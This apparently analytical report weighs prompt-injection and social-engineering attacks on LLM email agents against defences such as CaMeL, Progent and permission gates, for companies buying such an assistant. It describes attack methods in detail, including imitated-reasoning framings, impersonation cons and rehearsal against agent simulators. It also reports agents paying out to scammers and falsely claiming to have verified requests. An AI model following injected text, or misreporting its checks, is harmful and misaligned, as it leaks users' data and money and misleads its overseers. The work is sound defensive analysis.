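Hofer and colleagues' automatically generated attacks give some support to OpenAI's account of what works. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the token-by-token method GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time, while a method in which another language model wrote and revised the messages succeeded 45.2% of the time. A successful GCG message that they print is mostly gibberish around the attacker's request, while one from the other method reads like an urgent order from an administrator. But the model that wrote the messages had a list of strategies that included social engineering, and Hofer and colleagues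 attribute the gap to GCG's instability on a reasonable computing budget.

Attackers can also rehearse on a model. OpenAI trained an automated attacker that proposes a message, sends it to a simulator of the target agent and receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. It revises and retests the message several times before settling on a final version. A con artist can't repeat the same conversation with the same person and read that person's thoughts each time. Outside attackers don't get the record of the agent's reasoning, because OpenAI keeps it private.

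A phishing email has to be visible to its victim, so other people can see it too. An injection can be hidden from people, like one that The Decoder shows beneath an email signature, so an employee who checks the message may not notice it.

An employee who might lose a job over a false invoice has a reason to be careful that a model lacks, although fear of trouble can also help a con artist, as the restaurant calls show. Developers have an advantage over employers because they can correct every copy of a model at once. After finding the new attacks on Atlas, OpenAI trained a new version of the model against them and gave it to all Atlas users.

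### Whether the argument or the voice persuades

If models are deceived the way people are, a plausible story should work better than an absurd one. Ye and colleagues tested this on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests that the models almost always refused. They added text that imitated a model's private reasoning and ended by concluding that the request was allowed. The justification in the text was either plausible or absurd, such as the colour of the user's shirt. The plausible versions succeeded 63% of the time and the absurd ones 60%.

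The imitated style mattered far more than the argument, since removing the style and keeping the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. On one model, changing only the sentence structure cut it to 26%, and replacing a single two-word phrase cut it to 42%. A person deceived by a story would more likely reject the imitated style and accept a good excuse in almost any wording.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the models didn't examine the added text because they mistook it for their own reasoning. This mistake has no close human equivalent, since a person who takes a stranger for their manager still knows that the message isn't their own thought.

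Ye and colleagues found further evidence using "role probes", classifiers they trained to detect role labels in a model's activations. In four open models, they put messages written by real users under the label for tool output. The probes still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool.

In the agent tests, where attack success rose from 2% to 70% with the model's confusion, an agent had to summarise web pages containing a command to send a private file to an outside server. Ye and colleagues kept the command fixed but surrounded it with 212 different framings, some of which claimed that it came from the user. They scored how strongly the command itself registered as the user's text. The framings that made this claim were 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by score. Even among them, attacks with higher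 scores succeeded more often.

These results have limits. The comparisons of argument and style used harmful requests in a chat, which the model had been strongly trained to refuse. An email assistant often receives requests that would be proper if they came from someone else, and a believable story might matter more there. The four models Ye and colleagues probed are also fairly small, at 20 to 120 billion parameters. The agent tests separate deception from mistaken identity less cleanly than the shirt experiment does, because a false claim about who is speaking is itself a lie.

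### A con with and without injected commands

He, Han and colleagues (2026) tested deception more directly in *SEA*. They built more than 30 simulated applications, including banking, messaging and a password manager, and had an agent manage one person's affairs. The attacker was another language model, GPT-5.4, playing a role such as the user's mother calling from a hospital. It could only send messages, and it followed a plan that began with small requests, such as $50 for parking and food, before asking for larger sums or passwords. An attack succeeded if the agent made an unauthorised payment or gave away credentials.

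The researchers ran 160 tasks in Chinese and 160 in English, each once as a pure con and once with commands added to the attacker's messages, such as an order to ignore the safety rules and make the transfer. The table gives attack success rates for some of the models. The safety prompt added five rules, including one to confirm a requester's identity through an independent channel before any transfer.

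| Model | Chinese, con alone | Chinese, con with commands | English, con alone | English, con with commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety prompt | 0.6% | 45.0% | 16.3% | 70.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 53.7% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 72.5% | 83.8% |

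False stories succeeded against every model, even without injected commands. Adding commands made GPT-6 much easier to attack and Opus 4.6 much harder. With 160 tasks per language in each condition, differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. He et al. suggest that Opus recognised the commands as an attack and became more suspicious of the whole conversation.

The commands also changed how the attacks unfolded. Against Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the average loss per Chinese task fell from ¥3,536 to ¥891 when the attacker added commands, although the attack success rate rose slightly. He et al. explain that with commands, the agent either paid a small sum quickly or refused, which cut short the gradual escalation that led to larger losses. Gradual escalation often increases losses in scams against people too.

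He and colleagues conclude that resistance to social engineering and resistance to injected commands are independent abilities. Their results show that one can be strong when the other is weak, but not that the two are independent, because they never tested the commands without the con. There are other limits:

- The attacker was always GPT-5.4, and another attacker might have succeeded in different tasks.
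- The added commands were blunt, so Opus might do worse against subtler ones.
- The attacker conversed with the agent over many turns, whereas the training-day message arrives once, among material that the assistant fetched for a summary.

Together with Ye and colleagues' results, this suggests that models are vulnerable to both deception and mistaken identity, in proportions that vary by model. A supplier's evidence on one therefore doesn't cover the other. GPT-5.4's failure rate was only 0.6% with the safety prompt, but with commands added it failed in 45.0% of the Chinese tasks and 70.6% of the English ones, so a buyer who saw only the first figure would wrongly think it almost immune.

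### Whether models stop and check

The SEA benchmark also measures something close to the interruption reflex. The agents could telephone relatives, look up records and search the web, and their standard instructions told them to verify suspicious requests. In the Chinese tasks without injected commands, they checked about 14.5% of the points they should have, on average. DeepSeek-v4 checked most often, at 31.6%, but attacks on it still succeeded in 75.0% of tasks.

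Checking a request is useless if the attacker controls the channel used to check it. In a quarter of the tasks, accomplices answered the calls and confirmed the story. He et al. print a conversation in which DeepSeek's agent contacted all five people or services it was supposed to and still paid out $6,550. Agents also falsely claimed to have taken steps such as calling the police. Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims in the evaluation's Chinese tasks without commands. Reviewers should therefore use the log of tool calls, not the assistant's own account, to determine whether it verified a request.

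A safety prompt can help. It reduced attack success against GLM-5 in the Chinese con-only tasks from 61.8% to 36.9%. In a separate test with legitimate Chinese requests, it raised the share that GLM-5 completed after checking first from 10.0% to 82.5%. GPT-5.4 had an attack success rate of only 0.6%, but it also refused 55.0% of the legitimate requests with the safety prompt and 45.0% without it. It completed only 27.5% either way.

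### What training staff has achieved

The safety prompt is a model's closest equivalent to security training for employees. Organisations have long relied on such training to protect against phishing, but two large studies suggest that it has little benefit.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomised experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees and examined both the annual security course and "embedded" training, which teaches people about phishing as part of the simulated attacks. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity training programs don't prevent employees from falling for phishing scams* reports no significant relationship between having recently taken the annual course and falling for the emails.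 Witts's *Phishing Training Falls Short* puts the overall reduction in phishing rates at 1.7%.

According to SC Media UK's *Research*, 56% of the employees, roughly 10,900 people, clicked on at least one malicious link during the trial. More than a quarter failed at least twice, and one person failed every test. Even if training had stopped half of those clicks, an attacker who needed only one victim would still have had thousands.

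An earlier field study, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), also found embedded training ineffective as companies usually deliver it, and warned that it can have harmful side effects. Warnings worked better, as did asking employees to report suspicious emails, which created little extra work. Reporting could also protect an email assistant if the company removes a reported message from every mailbox before other people's assistants read it, but it wouldn't help against text that employees can't see.

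These findings weaken The Decoder's contrast between people who can learn and models that need fixing. They show that an organisation should not make its safety depend on everybody recognising a well-written lie. Training models can still help a good deal, as SecOPD's improvement over earlier defences shows. A developer can measure a model's mistakes, adjust the model directly and test the result thousands of times, which no employer can do with staff.

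That applies to any safeguard that asks the user to approve an action. If the office assistant asks whether to send a reply to the training-day organisers, an employee who believes the event is real will probably agree. The employee has a better chance of spotting the deception if the request shows the recipient's address and the data to be sent, as Safe Url does with information leaving a conversation. Even then, the employee has to make the kind of judgement that Ho and colleagues found hard to improve.

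### Why login keys protect a deceived person

The most successful technical defence against phishing for passwords is to replace the password with an origin-bound key, usually called a passkey or security key. The key works only on the website it was created for, so nobody has to recognise a fake page.

Suppose an employee registers a key with a payroll site at payroll.example. The employee's device creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private one and gives the site the public one. At each login, the site sends a fresh random number, called a challenge. The browser adds the address of the site it is actually connected to, and the device signs the result with the private key. The site checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the address is its own.

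An attacker now sends the employee to a perfect copy of the site at payroll-login.example. The employee is convinced and tries to log in. The browser looks for a key that belongs to the fake address and finds none, so it cannot sign anything. Even if the attacker relays a genuine challenge from the real site, the browser will not use the payroll key at the wrong address.

| Login method | What a deceived employee can give the fake site | Whether the attacker can use it on the real site |
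|---|---|---|
| Password | The password | Yes, until the employee changes it |
| Password and one-time code | Both | Yes, if the attacker passes them on before the code expires |
| Origin-bound key | No valid signature for the real site | No |

A one-time code still relies on the employee to notice the wrong address. With an origin-bound key, the browser does the checking instead, and it can always identify the site it is connected to. An attacker may still persuade a helpdesk to register a new key, steal the session after a genuine login, or ask for the password if the company keeps passwords as a fallback.

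Agents also need the protection of origin-bound keys. He and colleagues describe attacks in which the agent opened a phishing page, fetched the user's real credentials from the password manager and submitted them. If the account had accepted only an origin-bound key, and the agent could use that key only through a browser that enforced the address, the same mistake would not have given away the login. The agent could still have sent the attacker money from an account it was already using.

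### Which decisions an organisation can take away

Origin-bound keys work because software can reliably check the one fact that determines whether a login request is genuine. A genuine request for the payroll site comes from that site's address, so the browser doesn't have to judge the message that brought the employee there. Some of an email assistant's decisions also depend on facts that software can check however persuasive the message was, such as whether a recipient's address is outside the company or whether a bank account is already on the list of approved suppliers.

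Other decisions can't be checked against such a fact. Nothing in the mail system shows whether the organisers need an attendance figure, or whether an employee who wrote "please handle this" wanted the assistant to answer every question. A model or a person has to judge, and will sometimes be wrong. The organisation can still limit the harm from a wrong answer, as it does with the refund limit.

A buyer who accepts the phishing comparison should therefore ask the supplier which harmful actions remain impossible even when an attacker has completely convinced the model. OpenAI hopes that users will one day trust an agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". But careful organisations don't let even such colleagues change a supplier's bank details based only on an email. For the office assistant, the equivalent is a rule in ordinary software that stops it from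 sending home addresses to outside recipients, whatever the model has read.

For the decisions that remain with the model, the supplier should test cons and injected commands both separately and together, in every language the company uses. The con alone succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 18.1% of the Chinese tasks but 43.1% of the English ones, so a result in one language is weak evidence about another. The supplier should also report how often the assistant's logs show a real check before it acted.

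## The confused deputy: moving authority outside the model

A company can stop its office assistant from emailing home addresses to outsiders without knowing whether a stranger's lie misled the model or the model mistook the stranger's words for the employee's. In both cases, the assistant uses permissions the stranger lacks to do what the stranger wants. Engineers call such a program a confused deputy, and they had a solution to this problem decades before assistants could read email.

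### The compiler and the billing file

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier. Tymshare sold time on shared computers and offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in that directory.

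Tymshare kept its billing records in SYSX too. A customer who had learned the billing file's name gave that name to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the output destroyed the billing records.

Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious repairs. If the compiler refused every file in SYSX, it would block people with legitimate access to that directory. If it refused only the billing file, somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to specify whether it was using its own authority or the customer's, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen logical operators.

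Hardy's solution is a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a thing and gives its holder the right to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging output would supply a capability for their own file, and could supply one for the billing file only if they already had the right to write to it. The compiler would no longer handle file names, so a customer could not use one to misdirect it.

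### Why the cure fails inside a model

Tymshare's programmers knew whose authority each part of the compiler should use, so they could give one capability to the code that wrote the statistics and another to the code that wrote the debugging output. A language model has no separate code for the employee's wishes and the stranger's. It computes each tool call from the whole context, and Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest that it often infers who wrote a text from its style. A model that holds one capability for staff records and another for sending mail can use both on a stranger's behalf, even if nobody forged either.

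For this reason David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He argues that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but can only make a model's confusion less likely and less harmful. He takes the worst case to be whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. With the office assistant, the sender of the training-day message could look up employee records and send mail from the employee's account.

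Capabilities still work when software outside the model enforces them. If that software lets the assistant write only to one named colleague during a task, no email can extend that permission. But the attacker's text must not control which permissions the assistant receives.

### Permissions that fall with what the model reads

David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. A stranger can't look up the company's employee records, so an assistant that has read a stranger's email can't either. If the assistant has read text from several people, it gets only the privileges of the least trusted one.

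The rule has an ancestor in a model of data integrity that Kenneth Biba published in 1977, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* points out. Biba's model gives programs and data integrity levels, which represent how far they can be trusted. In one version, a program at level p that reads data at level d falls to

p′ = min(p, d)

and may then change only things whose level is no higher than p′.

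For the assistant, the employee's request might have level 2, a colleague's email level 1 and a stranger's email level 0. Suppose looking up records requires level 2, sending internal mail level 1, and showing the employee a summary level 0. The assistant starts at 2, drops to 1 when it reads a colleague's message and to 0 when it reads the training-day message. From then on it can only show the summary. Its level stays at 0 until it restarts with an empty context, although a trusted person can still approve a particular action.

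This protection works without detecting the attack, so clever wording doesn't help the attacker. It also makes the assistant less useful, because once it has read the morning's mail, it can't reply to any of it. More elaborate designs are meant to recover some of that usefulness, mostly by keeping outside text away from the part of the system that chooses actions.

### A planner that never sees outside text

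*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs. They share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside content. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the list contains a single call to fetch the mail. Software blocks any other call, so the training-day message can't add a records lookup. The pattern, which resembles control-flow integrity, fixes the actions but not their contents. If the employee asks the assistant to email the day's schedule to a manager, a malicious calendar entry can still rewrite the body of the email, though it can't change the recipient.

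The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, goes further. A privileged model receives the employee's request and can use tools but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to put the training venue in the calendar:

1. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the venue in the organisers' email.
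2. Ordinary software stores the answer in a variable, VENUE, without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model requests a calendar entry with VENUE as its location.
4. The software replaces VENUE with the stored text and creates the entry.

If the email contains a request for home addresses, the quarantined model may well follow it, but it can only return text. The calendar entry might then contain nonsense, but no home addresses leave the company.

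### Tracking each value

A hidden variable can still contain a harmful value, such as a false contact address to which the assistant then sends the headcount. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, checks for this by keeping a record of where values came from. Its privileged model writes a short program, along these lines:

```
message   = find_email("training day")
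address   = quarantined_model("Find the contact address", message)
headcount = count_attendees("training day")
send_email(to=address, body=headcount)
```

A purpose-built interpreter runs the program and records each value's source and who may read it. Here the address came from a stranger's email, while the headcount came from company records that only staff may read. Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks this information against the company's policy. If the policy forbids sending staff-only data to an address a stranger supplied, the interpreter stops and can ask the employee to approve the message. The request for home addresses never becomes a line of the program, because the model that wrote the program didn't read the email.

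CaMeL calls these records capabilities. They differ somewhat from Hardy's because they describe where a piece of data may go, whereas a capability for the statistics file authorized the compiler to write to that file.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, which uses a similar technique, taint tracking. FIDES labels data by integrity and confidentiality and passes the labels on to anything computed from that data. It can also hide selected content from its planner, so reading a mailbox doesn't have to lower the trust level of every later decision. On AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, FIDES completed a wide range of tasks with what its developers call a "modest loss in utility".

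### Rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) fits between an existing agent and its tools, whereas CaMeL replaces the way an agent runs. Progent expresses each permission as a rule on a tool's name and arguments, such as one that allows the assistant to send mail only to a particular address. Software checks every call against the rules and blocks any that no rule allows.

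A model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before it reads any outside text. Later it may propose changes. A program called an SMT solver, which decides whether logical conditions can all be true together, then compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so that the new policy allows nothing the old one blocked. Any other change needs approval.

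Suppose the employee forwards the training-day message and writes "please handle this". The first policy lets the assistant read that message and nothing more. After reading it, the model proposes adding permission to count the attendees and reply to the organisers. The solver identifies this as an expansion, so the employee has to approve it. If the message also leads the model to propose looking up the finance team's addresses, that is an expansion too, and the employee can refuse it. The solver cannot determine whether an expansion is appropriate.

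A company can also set fixed rules that take priority over the ones the model writes. One rule could forbid all mail to outside addresses, much as a refund limit binds staff whatever the customer says. But Progent checks only a call's name and arguments. Although it can recognise an outside address in the recipient field, it doesn't, unlike CaMeL, track whether the text in the body came from employee records.

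### The two Rules of Two

A company that can't build an interpreter or maintain a policy language might use a coarser limit. Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it.

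Meta adapted this from a rule in Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. Chromium code may combine at most two of untrustworthy input, a memory-unsafe language such as C++, and high privilege. A C++ program that decodes pictures from the web has the first two, so it must run in a sandbox with few permissions.

Meta's rule is more lenient than Chromium's. A language model is rather like code in an unsafe language that nobody can rewrite in a safe one, so under Chromium's rule an agent built on a language model would have to choose between untrusted input and high privilege. Meta divides privilege into access to data and power to act, and lets an agent that reads untrusted text keep one of them. Limiting an agent to two of the three properties doesn't make it safe, because an agent without access to private data could still delete a calendar or order goods by following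 instructions on a web page.

The office assistant has all three properties. The company can hardly remove the assistant's access to private data, because the mailbox itself is private. It could let the assistant read everything but have a person approve each outgoing message and each change, or let the assistant act freely but show it only text from trusted sources.

### What the tests show

*Adaptive Evaluation* reports that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the attacks it is designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. That seems reasonable for such protection, but AgentDojo's tasks suit a system that plans in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its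 plan after reading something. *DRIFT* (2025) identifies six open-ended tasks of this kind, such as carrying out an emailed to-do list, and reports that CaMeL completed none of them.

Li and colleagues built a set of 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require such changes of plan. Each also includes a helpful instruction from outside that the agent has to follow. The table gives results for agents built on GPT-4o. The DRIFT defence plans in advance but allows departures from the plan that pass a second check.

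| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

Progent did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, completing 25.0% of tasks when there was no attack, but the undefended agent completed 51.7%. Li and colleagues explain that Progent struggled to assign permissions accurately among many tools, and that its mistakes accumulated until it blocked almost everything useful.

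These tasks work against planning in advance as strongly as AgentDojo's favour it. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which removes the exception some of these designs rely on. Some of the same researchers developed DRIFT. An office's mix of work probably lies between the two benchmarks, so a buyer should count how many of its tasks depend on instructions in incoming mail.

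Progent's results call for similar caution. Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% without loss of utility. Their test simulated a careless user who approved every expansion of the policy, so the solver's check never prevented one. The low rate therefore depended on GPT-4o writing sensible rules for software to enforce. The rules GPT-4o wrote before reading any outside text had already cut the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, the rate fell to zero.

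On a second benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

In *Adaptive Evaluation*, the small independent test of June 2026, fixed attacks on Progent succeeded 4.2% of the time, and an attack tailored to the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time. The tailored attack tried to make the policy-writing model treat the malicious action as a routine, authorised step. Its gentler wording may also have made the agent less likely to follow it, so the low rate could be due to a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The test used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the policy writer. The researchers' company, LaunchSafe, develops agent security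 tools.

The June test provides more evidence about Progent's drawbacks for an email assistant than about its security benefits. No attacks succeeded on the workspace tasks, which include email, even without Progent, because the small model didn't follow the injected instructions. Yet the share of those tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 56.3% to 28.5% with Progent. Across the whole test, the agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task with Progent as without it.

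Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, tested CaMeL against attacks that may be better suited to an office setting. They rewrote 40 AgentDojo attacks so that each stayed on the user's topic, took effect only under a stated condition, and changed the content of an action without adding a new one. None of the original attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, but seven of the rewritten ones did. With CaMeL, one succeeded, and the agent completed 27.5% of the users' tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a model to remove injected instructions, three succeeded, and the agent completed 90% of the tasks. A difference of two attacks is too small to rank the defences on security, but the difference in completed tasks is large.

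The poorest results came from less structured agents, which act by typing commands into a computer's shell. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted Progent's rules and CaMeL's central principle to filter those commands. Neither adaptation measurably reduced attack success for any of five models, and with the adapted Progent rules the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. Nguyen and colleagues limit this conclusion to their own adaptations.

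Their scoring may also understate the filters' effect. A second model read the record of each run and counted the agent as compromised if it had adopted the attacker's goal, so an attempt that the filter blocked could still count as a compromise. Even so, a shell is hard to gate. A rule can specify the recipient of an email exactly, but one shell command can read a file, change another and contact a server.

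### What can still go wrong

All these designs depend on correctly tracking where data came from. If the employee pastes a stranger's text into a request, the software treats it as the employee's own. *Adaptive Evaluation* warns that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if somebody forgets to label it. Chang and colleagues describe a malicious rule that enters an assistant's memory from an outside document and returns in a later session as trusted guidance. Even a correct label can mislead, since a colleague may be dishonest.

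An attack may also succeed without any forbidden action. If a plan includes an email to the manager, an injection can put a false figure in it. If the assistant only writes summaries, the training-day message can make it report that the head of personnel has already approved the request for addresses, and the employee may then send the addresses. CaMeL explicitly does not aim to prevent such attacks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies the same gap in Progent, which checks tool calls but not the text an agent writes.

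A program can leak information without sending it. Suppose a program fetches a page from an outside website only if an employee's record shows a disability. The record stays inside the company, but the website's owner can learn what it contains by seeing whether the request arrives. An error can also leak information if it stops the program before a visible step. The CaMeL paper demonstrates one leak through an indirect dependency and another through errors that an attacker triggers. To prevent such leaks, the interpreter would have to track what influenced each decision as well as where each value came from, which would make it larger and harder to check.

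Most of these designs leave the decision to the user when the rules don't settle a question. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval, but the number of requests in a working day also depends on how many updates each task produces. The zero attack rate with human review came from an experiment about attacks, where reviewers had more reason to be careful than a busy employee would.

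The hardest cases are tasks where outside text has to determine the action. *Adaptive Evaluation* gives the example of reading an email and adding it to the calendar if it is a meeting request. It says the deepest open problem is the lack of a principled account of which such tasks can be made safe. A developer can handle some of them by fixing the possible actions in advance. In the calendar example, the quarantined model answers only yes or no, and ordinary software then either creates a provisional entry or does nothing. A malicious email can still cause an unwanted entry, but it can't trigger any other action. A request like "Please handle this" doesn't come with a list of possible actions, so the company has to write one, ask the employee, or accept that the assistant won't do the task.

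### Checking the gate

Security engineers call software that checks each action and allows or refuses it a reference monitor. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson wrote that a reference monitor must always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify. An assessor can check a supplier's gate against all three requirements.

To verify that the gate is always invoked, the assessor should list every way the assistant can affect anything and ask for the code that sends each one through the gate. The list should include tool calls, memory writes, file edits, and links or images in an answer that contact an outside server when the employee's screen displays them. Tallam cites an evaluation of the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which 36.8% of actions that changed something bypassed the check because the agent made them by editing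 files. The gate should also check permissions when the assistant acts, not only when the task begins, because an employee may lose access to a dataset in between.

A gate is tamper-proof only if text the assistant reads can't change its rules, its provenance labels or its record of approvals. If a model updates the rules after reading mail, someone or something that the mail can't influence has to approve each expansion of what the rules allow. The assessor should check that the supplier hasn't made approval automatic, as Shi and colleagues did for their main test. Approval requests should take the recipient and the data from the pending tool call, because the model's description of the action may repeat the attacker's account of it. The model also shouldn't hold passwords or keys that would let it reach a tool without going through the gate.

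The last requirement is that an engineer can read the rules and predict the verdict on any call. A short list of permitted calls that refuses everything else easily meets this requirement, but a second model that judges whether an action seems reasonable does not. CaMeL's interpreter is harder to verify than a short list, but it can catch a false address that a simple rule would miss. Exceptions also accumulate, and Hardy's fourteen operators are an example of where that can lead. The assessor should therefore ask to see the rules a real customer uses, not just the ones in the demonstration.

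A gate that passes all three checks can still enforce a bad policy. The assessor should give a skilled tester the complete rules and ask them to produce the worst result they can using only permitted calls. The June 2026 test did not include this attack, which was left for later work. The supplier should also run the company's ordinary tasks through the same gate and report how many the assistant completed and how often it asked the employee for approval.

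## Choosing safeguards for an email assistant under each comparison

A company that wants to buy the office assistant has to turn the five comparisons into requirements. The table applies each comparison to the assistant.

| Comparison | Property the old safeguard relied on | Does it hold here? | Safeguard it rightly suggests | Safeguard it wrongly suggests | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
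| SQL injection | A parser fixes the command's structure before outside text arrives | Not for mail the model reads, but it does for the database and screen that receive its output | Prepared statements behind the tools, and allow-lists for choices an email may make | Removing dangerous characters or phrases from incoming mail | The code that handles model output at each tool |
| Memory corruption | Hardware refuses to execute text that a program may still read | Not so far, because only training makes a model respect a label | Provenance labels that software assigns and no text can forge | Treating "built-in separation" as a non-executable bit | Adaptive attack results with whole emails labelled untrusted |
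| Side channels and randomised defences | The defender can calculate the attacker's odds | No, the odds depend on who writes the attack | Keeping outside text apart from secrets | Accepting a low average failure rate for an action nobody can undo | Failure rates per attempt and per scenario, with results for legitimate work |
| Phishing | Software checks the deciding fact or caps the loss | Only for facts that software can check, such as a recipient's address | Fixed limits on harmful actions | Awareness training or a safety prompt as the main defence | A list of actions that stay impossible when the model is fully convinced |
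| Confused deputy | Software knows whose authority each request uses | Not inside the model, but outside it wherever provenance is reliable | Permissions that fall once the assistant reads outside text | Giving the model several narrow credentials and trusting it to pick the right one | Every route to a tool, and the rules a real customer uses |

Each of the last three rows contains a safeguard that could keep the finance team's addresses inside the company even if the model fully obeyed the training-day message. The first two rows contain supporting safeguards. Prepared statements protect the database behind the assistant, and reliable labels let the controlling software identify whose text the assistant has read.

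### Where the comparisons agree and where they conflict

All five comparisons support limiting what a misled model can do. Web developers commonly let a search form's database account read a few tables and do nothing else, so an injected query can't delete anything. Browser makers moved websites into separate processes, and employers cap the refunds that staff can give. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list for language model applications, wants security teams to assume that AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled" and to enforce limits on what it can access, decide and do (OWASP, 2026).

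The comparisons conflict over whether to filter incoming mail. The comparison with SQL injection suggests cleaning the input, and the comparison with phishing suggests a spam filter. David C warns against blocking known phrases, and OpenAI reports that filters usually miss fully developed attacks. An inexpensive filter that catches crude attacks is still worth having if it rarely blocks genuine mail. For example, if an employee receives 1,000 genuine messages a month and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, the assistant misses ten messages, one of which may be a customer's complaint. The company can weigh the lost messages against the attacks the filter catches, but the filter should never be its reason for granting the assistant a permission.

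The comparisons also lead to different conclusions about training. The memory and phishing comparisons both favour training the model to be more resistant, whereas a control designed for a confused deputy has to work whatever the model does. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but adds that this won't always be feasible or cost-effective. A company that rents its model can't retrain it, so it can only choose between models. Resistance is still worth paying for, because rules on tool calls can't detect a misleading summary.

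Who is responsible also depends on the comparison. The developer who built the query is responsible for an SQL injection, while a missing boundary inside a model would be the model maker's fault. With phishing, companies are tempted to blame the employee who believed the message. In the confused deputy comparison, responsibility lies with whoever granted the permissions, which here means the supplier that connected the tools and the company that switched them on. This comparison is the most useful for a contract because those two can change the permissions straight away. But the company can restrict only what the product allows, so it has to ask for the permission settings it needs before it buys.

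The hardest disagreement is over whether to deploy the assistant at all. An engineer who expects a fix like the one for SQL injection might wait for it, or wrongly believe that it has arrived. Yet companies used software with memory errors for decades, and they employ people who fall for phishing. David C's test is whether the system can tolerate the remaining risk. The company can apply this test to each action instead of the whole product. It can probably tolerate an occasional misleading summary and almost any unwanted calendar entry, but not the release of everyone's home address. So it could deploy the assistant for summaries and calendar entries without the permission that makes that release possible.

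### A month of hostile mail

Suppose the assistant receives 20 hostile messages a month, and each has a 5% chance of making it email employee data to an outsider. All the figures in this example are invented. If the messages succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success in a month is

1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 64%

A better model or filter now halves the success rate to 2.5%. The monthly chance of at least one success falls to 40%, but over a year, with 240 messages, it is still 99.8%. The expected number of successes falls from twelve a year to six, but that improvement matters much less if a single leak exposes the whole staff directory. To bring the monthly chance down to 1%, the supplier would have to cut the success rate to about 0.05% per message, a hundredth of the original rate.

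Independence is a doubtful assumption. If all 20 messages were copies of one text and the assistant treated every copy alike, they would all succeed or all fail, and the monthly chance of a leak would be only 5%. The average would still be one success a month, because about one month in 20 would bring 20 successes. An attacker who learned from each failure would raise the monthly chance above the estimate that assumes independence, since later messages would succeed more often than earlier ones.

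If the company removes the assistant's permission to send external email, the chance of a leak by that route is zero, whether the model fails 5% or 50% of the time and whether or not the messages are independent.

This gives the employee more work. The assistant can still draft an answer to the training-day organisers, but the employee has to send it. Checking 60 outside messages a month at half a minute each takes half an hour. The assistant also can't answer customers while the employee is on holiday, which may have been the reason for buying it. A hurried employee might still send a draft that contains the addresses, so the company should also stop the assistant from looking up employee records while it works on outside mail.

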